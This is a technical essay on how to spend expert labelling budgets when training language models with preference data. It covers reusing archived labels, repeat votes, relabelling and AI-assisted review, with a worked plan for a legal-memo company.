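He, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *AIR*) also started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT but mixed responses from different sources within each pair. For each instruction, they collected four responses from Tulu and four from other open models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. They then trained with DPO on 30,000 pairs. Training on pairs that combined a Tulu response with one from another model gave an average benchmark score 1.38 points higher than using only other models' responses and 2.56 points higher than using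 only Tulu's. The score gaps within pairs had the same distribution in each condition, so easier contrasts can't explain the difference.

In a separate test with 14,000 pairs, He and colleagues added their improvements one at a time. Mixing was worthwhile, raising the average by 0.65 points, but requiring higher-scoring responses raised it by about twice as much, 1.36 points.

Pairing old responses with new ones requires more labeling when the judges are human experts. The automated judge scored every response separately, so the researchers could combine responses freely. An archived preference label covers only the two responses the old rater saw, so pairing one of them with a new response requires a new judgment. Li and Khashabi mixed whole pairs, which allows archived labels to be used as they are.

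Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, mixed the sources within a single response. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the first two to eight tokens, and the model in training wrote the rest. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they generated five responses, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and used the best and worst as a pair.

| Source of responses | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
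|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 65.8 | 46.9 |
| Model in training | 68.4 | 48.1 |
| Opening from the stronger model, rest from the model in training | 71.9 | 50.6 |

These are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. A few borrowed words raised the responses' reward and left them almost as typical of the model being trained as its own responses. The order of the first two rows depends on the model, though. A Mistral model with little previous training did much better with the stronger model's responses than with its own. This agrees with the idea that a model benefits from outside responses early in alignment and from its own later.

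An archive of good memos could supply openings in the same way, but the old labels would not apply to the finished responses, so experts or a reward model would have to judge them. One of the paper's examples shows the risk of leaving this to a reward model. The model refused a request for a specific event when it wrote alone. When it was given the opening "A few years ago", it wrote a detailed account and the reward went up, although an expert would want to know whether the event happened.

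### When the outside response always wins

He and colleagues also tested what happens when a response's source determines whether it wins. Half the responses still came from Tulu. In one version, the winner was always a high-scoring response from Tulu and the loser a low-scoring one from another model. The other version reversed the sources.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average of three benchmarks |
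|---|---|---|
| Either source | Either source | 29.4 |
| Tulu | Another model | 23.4 |
| Another model | Tulu | 15.9 |

Before this training, Tulu averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks. Always marking the outside response as preferred therefore left the model slightly worse than it started, even though the preferred responses were good. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial signs of where a response came from. DPO also kept making the model's own responses less likely, regardless of their quality.

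The same mistake looks like a way to save expert time. A team with a file of approved memos could pair each one with the current model's draft, assume the approved memo is better and train on the result. That assumption may be true for most pairs, but it is safer to have a judge compare them and keep the pairs in which the new draft wins. Pan and colleagues did this in their test of on-policy data, where the reward model compared the model's best new response with the archived winner and could rank either higher.

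Letting a judge choose the preferred response does not always make a mixture work. Wang and colleagues also tried adding one response from Qwen to four from the model being trained, using a variant of DPO that gives less weight to unlikely responses. Gemma scored 72.3, compared with 68.4 from ordinary DPO on its own responses, but Llama scored 36.1, compared with 48.1. They suspect that the variant made Llama forget earlier training, so the mixture may not be the cause. A team should still check how often the outside response wins before training on the mixture.

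### How developers have reused earlier labels

Developers have generally kept their old labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training summarisers, trained every reward model on all the labels collected up to that point. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) did the same over three rounds of DPO.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered labels on the latest model's responses to keep the reward model accurate on them. Meta had initially used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets while its own labels were arriving. It kept them in the training data because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

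The third version of Meta's model trained only on responses sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Later versions also trained on the best responses from all earlier rounds. Meta reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures. A reward model had selected the reused responses, so this result is weak evidence about the value of old human judgments.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, over six rounds, Meta trained its reward model on all the available preference labels but used only the latest batches for DPO. This division makes sense because varied old responses help a reward model score new ones, whereas DPO moves the policy directly towards or away from the responses in its data.

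*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account, covering the models behind Meta's social chat characters. Human annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and each new reward model was trained on all the batches so far. The figures below show the reward models' accuracy in ranking responses to existing conversations, for four batches from 2024.

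| Latest batch in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost 15 points of accuracy on pairs collected less than a month later. On annotators' own conversations with the model, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, no better than guessing. Adding each new batch restored accuracy on that batch with almost no loss on the earlier ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly constant.

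If the annotators' standards had reversed over those three months, one reward model should have fit all four batches poorly. Its success suggests that the responses and conversations changed more than the standards did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a reward model can learn to recognise each batch by its style and apply a different standard to it. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on the December labels alone, so although it shows that the old labels did little harm, it doesn't show whether they helped.

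In the same report, Nie and colleagues tested a third kind of age, that of the prompts. They trained the same starting model separately on conversations with the latest deployed model and on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on users, the recent conversations increased average use among active users by 10.6% and a measure of the number of users by 1.6%. Engagement is a poor measure of the quality of legal or medical answers. But refreshing prompts requires no expert judgments if a reward model scores the responses, so it is worth trying before buying labels.

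Meta also reused Llama 3.1's preference labels in a small DPO stage to keep the chat model competitive on general benchmarks. By the seventh version, the model's score had fallen from 68.0 to 50.5 on a maths benchmark and from 86.0 to 66.6 on a coding benchmark. Old labels for a skill may slow its decline when most of the training targets other skills, but they did not prevent it here.

### A direct test of old judgments

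Few of these experiments can show what happens when the judgments are out of date.

| Experiment | Judge | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | One reward model | Age of the responses |
| Li and Khashabi, on UltraFeedback | One reward model | Source of the responses |
| He and colleagues | One language model | Source of the responses |
| Wang and colleagues | One reward model | Source of the responses |
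| Pan and colleagues | One reward model | Source and quality of the responses |
| Nie and colleagues | Human annotators over three months | Responses and judgments together |

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares two runs that used the same number of human labels. One used about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses, and the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages of the project. The later responses were also judged later, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of newer responses from the effect of newer judgments.

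The summarisation project came closest to measuring how judgments age. Most batches included comparisons between reference summaries and summaries from the same baseline model, so the team could check whether labellers' preferences were changing. The rate at which labellers chose one over the other stayed about the same, within noise. This is reassuring for a project with a steady panel and steady instructions, though opposing changes could cancel out in a single overall rate.

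*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) assumes that preferences drift and gives older labels less weight in DPO. If a label lost 10% of its weight each month, a year-old label would count for 28% of a new one. This suits gradual drift but works poorly when instructions change, because every earlier label on the affected topics may be wrong while earlier labels on other topics are still good.

A direct test would use three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of pairs:

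1. archived responses with the archived labels
2. the same archived responses with labels from current experts
3. the current model's responses with labels from current experts

The team would train the same starting model several times on each set and have current experts compare the resulting policies without knowing which set each came from. The first two sets differ in their judgments, and the last two differ in their responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected new judgments on existing pairs, as the second set requires, but it favoured pairs that resembled its reward model's mistakes, whereas this test would need pairs selected at random.

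The second set could also do better just because the current panel is more careful. To check, the researchers could use repeated ratings to estimate the noise in the panel's and the archive's labels, then add random errors to a copy of the panel's labels until the two were about equally noisy. Any remaining advantage would point to a real change in standards.

With 5,000 pairs in each set, the new labels would take about 780 hours at 4.7 minutes each. Reliably detecting a 55% win rate takes roughly 780 comparisons, so the two tests would add about 120 hours. At $90 an hour, the whole experiment would cost around $82,000. Most teams with an archive could not afford that, though a large developer could afford it once.

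A simulation would cost far less. Researchers could repeat Li and Khashabi's experiment using one reward model to label the archived pairs and a second, whose preferences differ from the first's in known ways, to label the new pairs and evaluate the result. By varying how much the two reward models differ, they could find the point at which an even mixture of archived and new labels stops beating new labels alone.

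## Better labels or more labels

Suppose a team has set aside 3,000 expert judgments for fresh labels. It can have one expert judge each of 3,000 pairs, or have three experts judge each of 1,000 pairs and keep the majority answer. If each expert picks the better response 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of the three are:

```
q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896
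```

The choice is therefore between 3,000 labels that are 80% accurate and 1,000 that are 89.6% accurate.

Random errors pull measured preferences towards an even split. If each label is correct with probability p, the errors multiply any lead by 2p − 1, so at 80% accuracy a 10-point lead becomes 6 points. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so each label is worth about (2p − 1)² of a perfect one.

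| Accuracy of one expert | Accuracy of three votes | Worth of 3,000 single labels | Worth of 1,000 three-vote labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 30 perfect labels | 22 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 480 | 323 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1,080 | 627 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 1,920 | 891 |

Single labels are the better use of the budget in every row. The team can reduce the number of repeat votes by asking a third expert only when the first two disagree. At 80% accuracy, each pair then needs 2.32 votes on average, so the budget covers 1,293 pairs. These are equivalent to 811 perfect labels, still well below the 1,080 for single labels.

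### When repeat votes are worth the cost

The calculation assumes that preparing new pairs takes no expert time. This is nearly true when a model writes the responses, but a realistic legal task may need an expert to assemble a case file first. If preparing an item takes as long as u judgments, the same time yields 3,000/(1 + u) single labels or 3,000/(3 + u) three-vote labels. At 80% accuracy, three-vote labels become the better use of that time once u is above about 1.7. Reading the file doesn't count towards u, because every expert who judges the item has to read it.

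Random errors also cancel only when many labels address the same question. If a dataset has only one pair about the safe dose of a drug and its label is wrong, no other label corrects it. Three votes on a pair cut the risk of a wrong label from 20% to about 10%, which is worth the extra labels for a small group of pairs where a mistake would be dangerous.

For test sets, the best choice depends on what the team wants to measure. If it only wants to know which of two models wins more often, errors shrink the lead just as they do in training, and collecting one vote per prompt on more prompts is best. But errors distort an absolute rate. Suppose 5% of a model's treatment plans are dangerous. Experts who judge each plan correctly 80% of the time will mark 23% of them as dangerous, and majority votes of three such experts will mark 14%. The team can correct for a known error rate, but a small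 mistake in that rate changes the estimate a lot. If it corrected the 23% figure believing its experts were 78% accurate, it would estimate that 1.8% of the plans were dangerous. If it believed they were 82% accurate, it would estimate 7.8%.

Sometimes the disagreement is worth measuring, for instance when a team wants to know whether an answer would satisfy most physicians or only half of them. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed number of ratings, comparisons of two models can be more reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that 1,000 ratings in total were enough on every dataset they tried, for at least one way of scoring the models. The design that needed the fewest ratings in total almost always had more than ten per item. Scores that use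 the whole spread of answers gained most from repeated ratings, so these results don't apply to a simple win rate.

### What the relabelling studies found

Two early studies found that repeat labels could improve a model more than new ones, even when new items were free. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, added random errors to the labels in 12 public datasets and trained decision trees, which sort items through a series of yes-or-no tests. On a mushroom classification task with labels that were 60% accurate, relabelling 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones. With 80% accuracy and 50 examples, labelling new examples worked better, because the model still had a lot to learn from them. When preparing an item cost three times as much as labelling it, collecting five labels per item worked better than collecting one on 11 of the 12 datasets at 60% accuracy,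 and equally well on the other.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, looked for the conditions that decide the matter, again with artificial errors.

- Flexible models gain more from repeats, because they can fit the errors as well as the pattern. With 500 labels at 75% accuracy, decision trees did better on repeat labels, while simple linear models did better on single ones.
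- Repeats help most when raters are moderately accurate. Majority voting improves labels most when each rater is right 73% to 79% of the time.
- Small budgets favour repeats. For decision trees and 75% accurate raters, single labels overtook repeats only at about 60,000 labels. At 55% accuracy, they did so at about 4,000.

Lin and colleagues exempt test sets, for which they consider high accuracy essential.

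These results seem to favour repeat labels for reward models, because reward models are much more flexible than decision trees. But language models have learned a great deal before they see the first label, and the evidence on them favours labelling more examples instead. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared ways to spend 12,000 annotations on four language tasks, using three models with up to 750 million parameters. They drew each annotation from crowdworkers' answers, so the errors were real.

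| Task | 12,000 single labels | 4,000 three-vote labels | 10,000 single labels, 1,000 of them relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Logical inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

The scores are averages over the models. Three-vote labels did worse than single labels in all 11 combinations of task and model, including with the largest model.

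### Relabelling only the likely errors

The last column of the table shows the method that Chen, Yu and Bowman recommend. They label 10,000 examples once and train a model on them. They then pick the 1,000 examples whose labels the model fits worst, buy two more labels for each, keep the majority answer and train again. This method beat single labels in 10 of the 11 combinations, but most of the gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so its advantage is uncertain. The choice of examples clearly mattered, because relabelling 1,000 random examples gave lower scores than not relabelling at all.

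The same arithmetic explains this pattern. Suppose 10,000 labels are 80% accurate, but 57% of the 1,000 that the model fits worst are wrong, which was the error rate among the selected labels in the sentiment task. The table shows the value of each way to use 2,000 more judgments if they are also 80% accurate.

| Use of the last 2,000 judgments | Wrong labels corrected, net | Total worth in perfect labels |
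|---|---|---|
| Two more votes on 1,000 random pairs | 96 | 3,830 |
| One vote on each of 2,000 new pairs | None | 4,320 |
| Two more votes on the 1,000 worst-fitting pairs | 346 | 4,480 |

The advantage of targeted relabelling is only about 4%, and it depends on experts being as accurate on the selected pairs as on any others. That is doubtful, because a model fits a label badly when the pair is hard as well as when the label is wrong. If experts are right on less than about 74% of the selected pairs, new pairs are a better use of the budget. A team can test this by comparing how often experts agree with one another on the selected pairs and on random ones.

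Chen, Yu and Bowman tried several splits on the sentiment task. In the best one, two-thirds of the budget went to labelling 8,000 examples and the rest to relabelling 2,000 of them. A team with an archive has, in effect, already done the first round of labelling. It can train a model on the archive and use a modest share of its expert judgments to recheck the labels the model fits badly. If the old raters had a consistent bias, however, the model will fit the biased labels well, and this check will miss them.

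Requesting more votes for the pairs whose votes are most evenly split works poorly. Sheng and colleagues point out that if raters are 60% accurate and vote 600 to 400, the majority answer is almost certainly right, even though the votes are divided. A rule based on the split keeps requesting votes for such items and never returns to items on which the first few raters happened to make the same error. The best rule they tested combined uncertainty about the votes with the model's uncertainty. It averaged 79.5% accuracy across the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% when every item got the same number of votes.

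### What newer work adds

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, are noisy. It also notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise the errors. Both points weaken the case for single labels, because the formula assumes that errors are random and that training averages them out.

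The latest evidence still favours spreading votes across items, at least for labelling emotions in dialogue. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 budgets, and spreading the votes beat concentrating them on fewer items every time. The first extra vote on an item improved predictions 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second.

Estimating each annotator's reliability can provide some of the benefit of repeat labels without buying any. *RE-PO* (2025) does this during training and gives less weight to labels from unreliable annotators. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7 to 41.1, and a Mistral model's from 28.8 to 31.8. A small expert panel may gain less. Among HealthBench's physicians, for example, excluding the outliers barely changed how much they disagreed. The method could also give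 too little weight to an expert who is right when most of the panel is wrong.

Voting can also be wasteful when experts differ in skill. Sheng and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote. For three experts who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, it gives 90.2%, hardly better than the best expert alone. For experts who are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, it gives 91%, worse than the best expert alone. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out more generally how much noise majority voting can tolerate and still be the best way to combine labels.

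Discarding labels can help when the remaining ones are more accurate. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label the pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained a larger model on the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident. The larger model scored 67.7, compared with 65.9 when it trained on all the small model's labels and 64.4 when it trained on the human ones. The scores came from a separate reward model, so they don't measure expert opinion. But the approach could free experts to label the pairs on which a model is unsure.

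*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends more effort per training pair when human labels are scarce. It builds each pair around the best of N responses and suggests a larger N for small datasets. Finding the best of eight responses in a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons, or about 33 minutes of expert time at 4.7 minutes each. The paper gives the number of comparisons as log₂N, or three for eight responses, but that is the number of rounds. The advice may suit images, where people can spot the best of eight at a glance, but it is much less attractive for legal memos.

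### Mistakes that every expert shares

Repeat votes remove errors only if the experts' errors are independent. If a court overturned a precedent last month and nobody on the panel has heard, all the experts will prefer the memo that relies on the old rule, and more votes from them won't help.

For example, suppose the whole panel is wrong on 10% of pairs, and each expert makes independent errors on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Three votes raise accuracy to 87%, compared with 89.6% if all errors were independent, and no number of votes can raise it above 90%. New pairs labelled by the same panel will contain the same kind of shared error. Sheng and colleagues expected correlated errors in practice but didn't include them in their experiments.

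Independent errors usually produce split votes, but when experts all make the same mistake, they agree on the wrong label. In this example, about 14% of the unanimous three-vote labels are wrong, and a team that reviewed only disagreements would miss these errors. An expert who checked 20 unanimous labels against primary sources, such as statutes and recent rulings, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Adding an expert from another firm or speciality may also help, because that person is less likely to have the same gap in knowledge.

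### Correct answers or comparisons

A team can pay an expert to work out the correct answer rather than to judge which of two answers is better. This takes longer but gives more information. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a budget between these two kinds of feedback when estimating a statistic, such as an average or the strength of a relationship.

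Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL) is a method for a setting in which two AI models estimate the answer for every item at no cost. A person can compare the two estimates to show which is closer to the truth. Getting the correct answer costs ρ times as much as a comparison, and also shows which estimate is closer.

1. Use an initial set of items with correct answers to measure how informative each kind of judgment is.
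2. For each remaining item, set the probabilities of buying the correct answer, a comparison or nothing, so that the final estimate has the smallest variance the budget allows.
3. Buy the judgments and combine all three groups of items into one estimate.

In a simpler version that doesn't choose between individual items, the best plan includes comparisons if:

```
ρ > (e1 − e3) / (e2 − e3)
```

Here e3 is the share of the variation that the free information explains, e2 is the share explained once a comparison is added, and e1 is the share explained by the correct answer. Suppose these are 40%, 50% and 100%. The right-hand side is then 60/10, or 6. If a comparison takes 4.7 minutes and a correct answer takes an hour, ρ is about 13, which is more than 6, so the team should collect some comparisons.

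The budget can't all go to comparisons. Suppose the two models value a legal claim at $100,000 and $120,000. An expert will say that $120,000 is closer whether the right figure is $115,000 or $200,000. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of feedback that consists of correct answers approaches zero, provided those answers contain information that the comparisons lack.

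On 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on correct answers, with about the same coverage. But the comparisons were calculated from the human ratings, so they had none of the errors that people make. The method also needed an initial set of 1,000 rated requests, which weren't counted in the budget or used in the final estimate. Most expert budgets couldn't cover that many. PCAL is a better fit for measuring a model's quality than for training one, and even then only if the team already has a large set of correct answers.

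### Demonstrations or comparisons

An expert can also write a demonstration, which is a good response for the model to imitate. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They trained models first on the demonstrations, then on the comparisons with DPO. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on four tasks, using models of up to 8 billion parameters that had no earlier instruction training.

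When demonstrations and comparisons cost the same, demonstrations alone worked best below about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, a mixture worked better, and the best share of comparisons grew with the budget, often to three for every demonstration. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in maths. The untrained models often answered without showing any steps, and comparisons alone didn't teach them the required format. Spending 10% of the budget or less on demonstrations before comparisons raised maths performance by 15% to 20%.

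Writing a legal memo takes far longer than comparing two, so it is unrealistic to assume that expert demonstrations and comparisons cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues varied the price, demonstrations were worth buying in large numbers only for small budgets or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. A team with an archive has another reason to favour comparisons, because its starting model has probably already learned the basic format. Demonstrations are still useful when the model never produces the kind of response experts want. If experts want a table of risks and no draft includes one, a few dozen demonstrations can supply examples that comparisons between the drafts cannot.

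### Outputs that experts can barely judge

On very hard material, quick judgments may be only slightly better than guesses. Suppose experts pick the better of two technical proofs 55% of the time after five minutes and 80% of the time after fifty. By the formula, the longer review gives 3.6 times as much information per minute. It would take about 70 independent five-minute votes, or nearly six hours of expert time, to match the accuracy of one fifty-minute review.

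More generally, a review that takes ten times as long has to make 2p − 1 about 3.2 times as large to justify the extra time. Starting from 60% accuracy, that means reaching at least 82%. Starting from 80%, even perfect accuracy would not be enough. Longer reviews are therefore best kept for pairs on which quick reviews are barely better than chance. A team can find out where this happens by timing experts on a few dozen pairs whose answers it has already established.

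In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested a similar trade-off on yes-or-no language tasks. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a careful label and $0.10 for a weak one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the weak labels first and then on the careful ones.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Share of money spent on weak labels |
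|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With the smallest budgets, the team could not afford enough careful labels to train on, so weak ones worked better. With mid-sized budgets, the model learned the general task from weak labels, and careful ones corrected its mistakes. Adding two worked examples to each prompt cost almost nothing and raised accuracy on a $65 budget from 70% to 75%.

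These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Larger models needed fewer careful labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a knowledge test after training on ten. Today's models are much stronger, so for tasks where the model already has the knowledge and only needs to learn what the question is, careful labels probably become the better choice at smaller budgets than the table suggests. The weak labels also came from a small language model, whereas hurried experts may make more consistent mistakes, such as trusting the more polished proof, and a strong model could easily learn those mistakes.

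### Experts who review with AI help

An AI assistant can point out a possible flaw in a proof, so that the expert checks one step instead of the whole proof. Another form of assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments in which judges reached better verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. The judges worked under an artificial handicap, which let the researchers compare their verdicts with known answers. It is harder to tell whether assistance helps when even the best experts are unsure of the answer.

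Assistance can also turn independent errors into shared ones. Suppose experts are right 70% of the time without help, and an assistant is right 85% of the time. Each expert independently adopts the assistant's answer on 70% of pairs and uses their own judgment on the rest.

| | Without help | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one expert | 70% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy of three votes | 78.4% | 84.8% |
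| Agreement between two experts | 58% | 81% |
| Accuracy that this agreement would imply if errors were independent | 70% | 89% |

The assistant makes the labels more accurate, but it raises their apparent accuracy by more. Accuracy estimated from agreement between experts is 89%, but the true figure is 80.5%. As the team buys more votes, the accuracy of the majority levels off at about 85%, which is the assistant's own accuracy. The remaining errors follow the assistant's weaknesses, so the policy can learn them in training. This is most worrying when the assistant and the policy come from the same model family, because the assistant may miss the very flaws that the policy tends to produce.

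Several precautions can limit the problem:

- Have experts record a provisional answer before they see the assistant's comments. The team can then measure how often they change their minds, and in which direction.
- Leave a random share of pairs without assistance, and compare the features that experts reward in the two groups.
- Include some pairs with known answers and deliberately wrong advice, to see how often experts follow it.
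- Ask the assistant for the best case against each response instead of a verdict.

Test labels need stricter treatment than training labels. If experts use the same assistant to judge both the training pairs and the final policy, a policy that has learned the assistant's mistakes will get credit for repeating them. At least part of the test set should come from experts who work without assistance and have enough time to check the answers themselves.

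## A worked plan for 250 expert hours

The case in this section is invented. A company that drafts legal memos with AI has an archive of 20,000 comparisons that outside lawyers made last year on an older model's memos. It now has a new model and 250 hours from a panel of five lawyers, enough for 3,000 comparisons at five minutes each.

Five minutes per comparison is a cautious estimate. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two pieces of legal work and 4.7 minutes to score one against a rubric. Experts that quick would make about 7,800 comparisons in 250 hours, so a budget that allows 4.7 minutes per comparison is too pessimistic for them. But *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) recorded about seven minutes for each pair of long answers to difficult queries. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people needed less than a minute for a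 simple choice but about six minutes when they also explained it aloud. The company wants short written reasons for some choices, so it keeps the five-minute estimate.

| Purchase | Judgments | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of archived pairs | 300 | How far to trust the archive |
| Second opinions on audited pairs | 100 | How consistent the panel is |
| Pilot on the new model's memos | 400 | Which labels to train on |
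| Three rounds of 600 | 1,800 | Whether to continue, switch or stop |
| Final test | 400 | Whether to release the result |

If each lawyer gives ten hours a week, the panel makes 600 judgments a week and the plan takes five weeks. The team picks the 400 test prompts at the start and keeps them out of training. The lawyers judge them only at the end, because labels collected earlier would describe a model the team is about to replace. Each test prompt should also come from a different client file. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on one reading test with many questions per passage, the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

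### Reading the audit

Suppose two current lawyers agree on 84 of the 100 pairs that both judged, and the panel agrees with the archive on 234 of 300, or 78%. The agreement formulas then give the accuracy of each set of labels, and the ratio of the two gives the worth of an archived label:

```
current label:   (1 + √(2·0.84 − 1)) / 2              = 0.91
archived label:  (0.78 + 0.912 − 1) / (2·0.912 − 1)   = 0.84
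relative worth:  ((2·0.84 − 1) / (2·0.912 − 1))²      = 0.68
```

If the old raters' errors were random, an archived label carries about 0.68 times as much information as a fresh one, and the whole archive is worth about 13,600 fresh labels. These estimates are rough because the 84% comes from only 100 second opinions and has a margin of error of about 7 points. That error alone means an archived label could be worth anywhere from about half a fresh label to a whole one.

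An 84% agreement rate is also fairly high. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time. At that rate, the 2,200 fresh labels in the pilot and the three rounds would carry as much information as about 940 perfect labels, down from about 1,500 at 84%.

The team then looks at the 66 disagreements. In 45 of them, the current lawyers chose the shorter memo and the archived label was for the longer one. With 66 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 200 tries, so a preference shift looks likely.

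An even split is only an approximate baseline, though, because a more accurate panel's corrections lean towards whichever kind of memo is better. If the shorter memo were better in 60% of pairs, random errors alone would lead the more accurate panel to choose it in 53% of disagreements. Even if it were better in every pair, the figure would be only 67%. The audit found 68%, so random errors are a poor explanation, at least if each panel makes errors equally often on every kind of pair. Lawyers may well prefer longer memos overall, which would put the baseline below 50% and make the result even more surprising.

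The current lawyers choose the shorter memo 8 points more often than the archive does (24 of 300), give or take 5 points. Length is only one of the things a reward model learns, and others may not have shifted at all. Suppose the typical shift across all of them is 3 points. The effective-number formula then gives:

| Explanation for the disagreements | Worth of the whole archive |
|---|---|
| Random errors only | 13,600 fresh labels |
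| A typical shift of 1 point | About 2,200 |
| A typical shift of 3 points | About 270 |

The team has enough expert time for 2,200 fresh training labels. The archive is worth six times that many in the first row and about an eighth as many in the last, and an audit of 300 pairs can't show which row is closer to the truth. The formula is also exact only for estimating a single quantity, so the team needs to train some models to measure the archive's value.

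Giving the archive less weight is safer than balancing it so that long and short memos win equally often, because the preference for longer memos may be partly justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. In legal work, length and quality are hard to separate. *JudgmentBench* estimates that about 66% of lawyers' above-chance preference for the better memos is associated with length, and notes that careful treatment of edge cases may need more words.

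### The pilot

In a pilot, the lawyers compare 400 random pairs of the new model's memos. The team then trains three reward models, one on the archive, one on the pilot labels, and one on both. In the combined model, each archived label counts for 1/73 of a new one, the weight that a 3-point shift implies. To avoid testing a model on its own training data, the team splits the pilot pairs into five parts, trains on four and predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every pair has a prediction.

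| Training labels | Accuracy on pilot pairs |
|---|---|
| Archive | 68% |
| Fresh | 63% |
| Both | 72% |

Because the lawyers' own labels contain errors, even a model that always gave the panel's settled view would match at most about 91% of them. By the agreement formula, the ceiling for a model trained on the expert labels in the paper on research reports could be as high as 83%, well above the 71.4% agreement between experts that the paper treats as the practical ceiling. Agreement between two experts is lowered by both experts' mistakes, while a model that made no mistakes of its own would disagree with an expert only when the expert was wrong.

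The model trained on both archived and new labels is clearly better than the one trained on new labels alone. They pick different winners on 120 pairs, and the mixed model is right on 78 of them. Its lead over the model trained only on archived labels is less certain. Those two differ on 80 of the 400 pairs, and the mixed model is right on 48. If each model were equally likely to be right on those 80 pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

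### What 400 items can detect

The pairs on which two reward models agree show nothing about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for tests with right and wrong answers. Only the disagreements count. Let n be the number of pairs and d the share on which the models pick different winners. If the models are equally good, each of the d·n disagreements is a coin toss, and the measured gain varies around zero with a standard deviation of:

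```
√(d·n) / n = √(d/n) = √(0.2/400) = 2.2 points
```

A gain is significant at the usual 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard deviations, or 4.4 points. The 4-point lead in the pilot is just below that. A true gain of 4.4 points would reach significance only about half the time, because chance lowers the measured gain as often as it raises it. A true gain must be 2.8 standard deviations, or 6.3 points, for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

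| Share of pairs on which the models differ | Smallest significant gain, 400 pairs | Gain found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 10% | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 20% | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 40% | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |

If the models differ on a fifth of pairs, detecting a 2-point gain 80% of the time would take about 3,900 judgments, more than the whole budget. Errors in the lawyers' labels also shrink every measured gain, so the pilot's 4-point gain corresponds to about 5 points against the panel's settled view.

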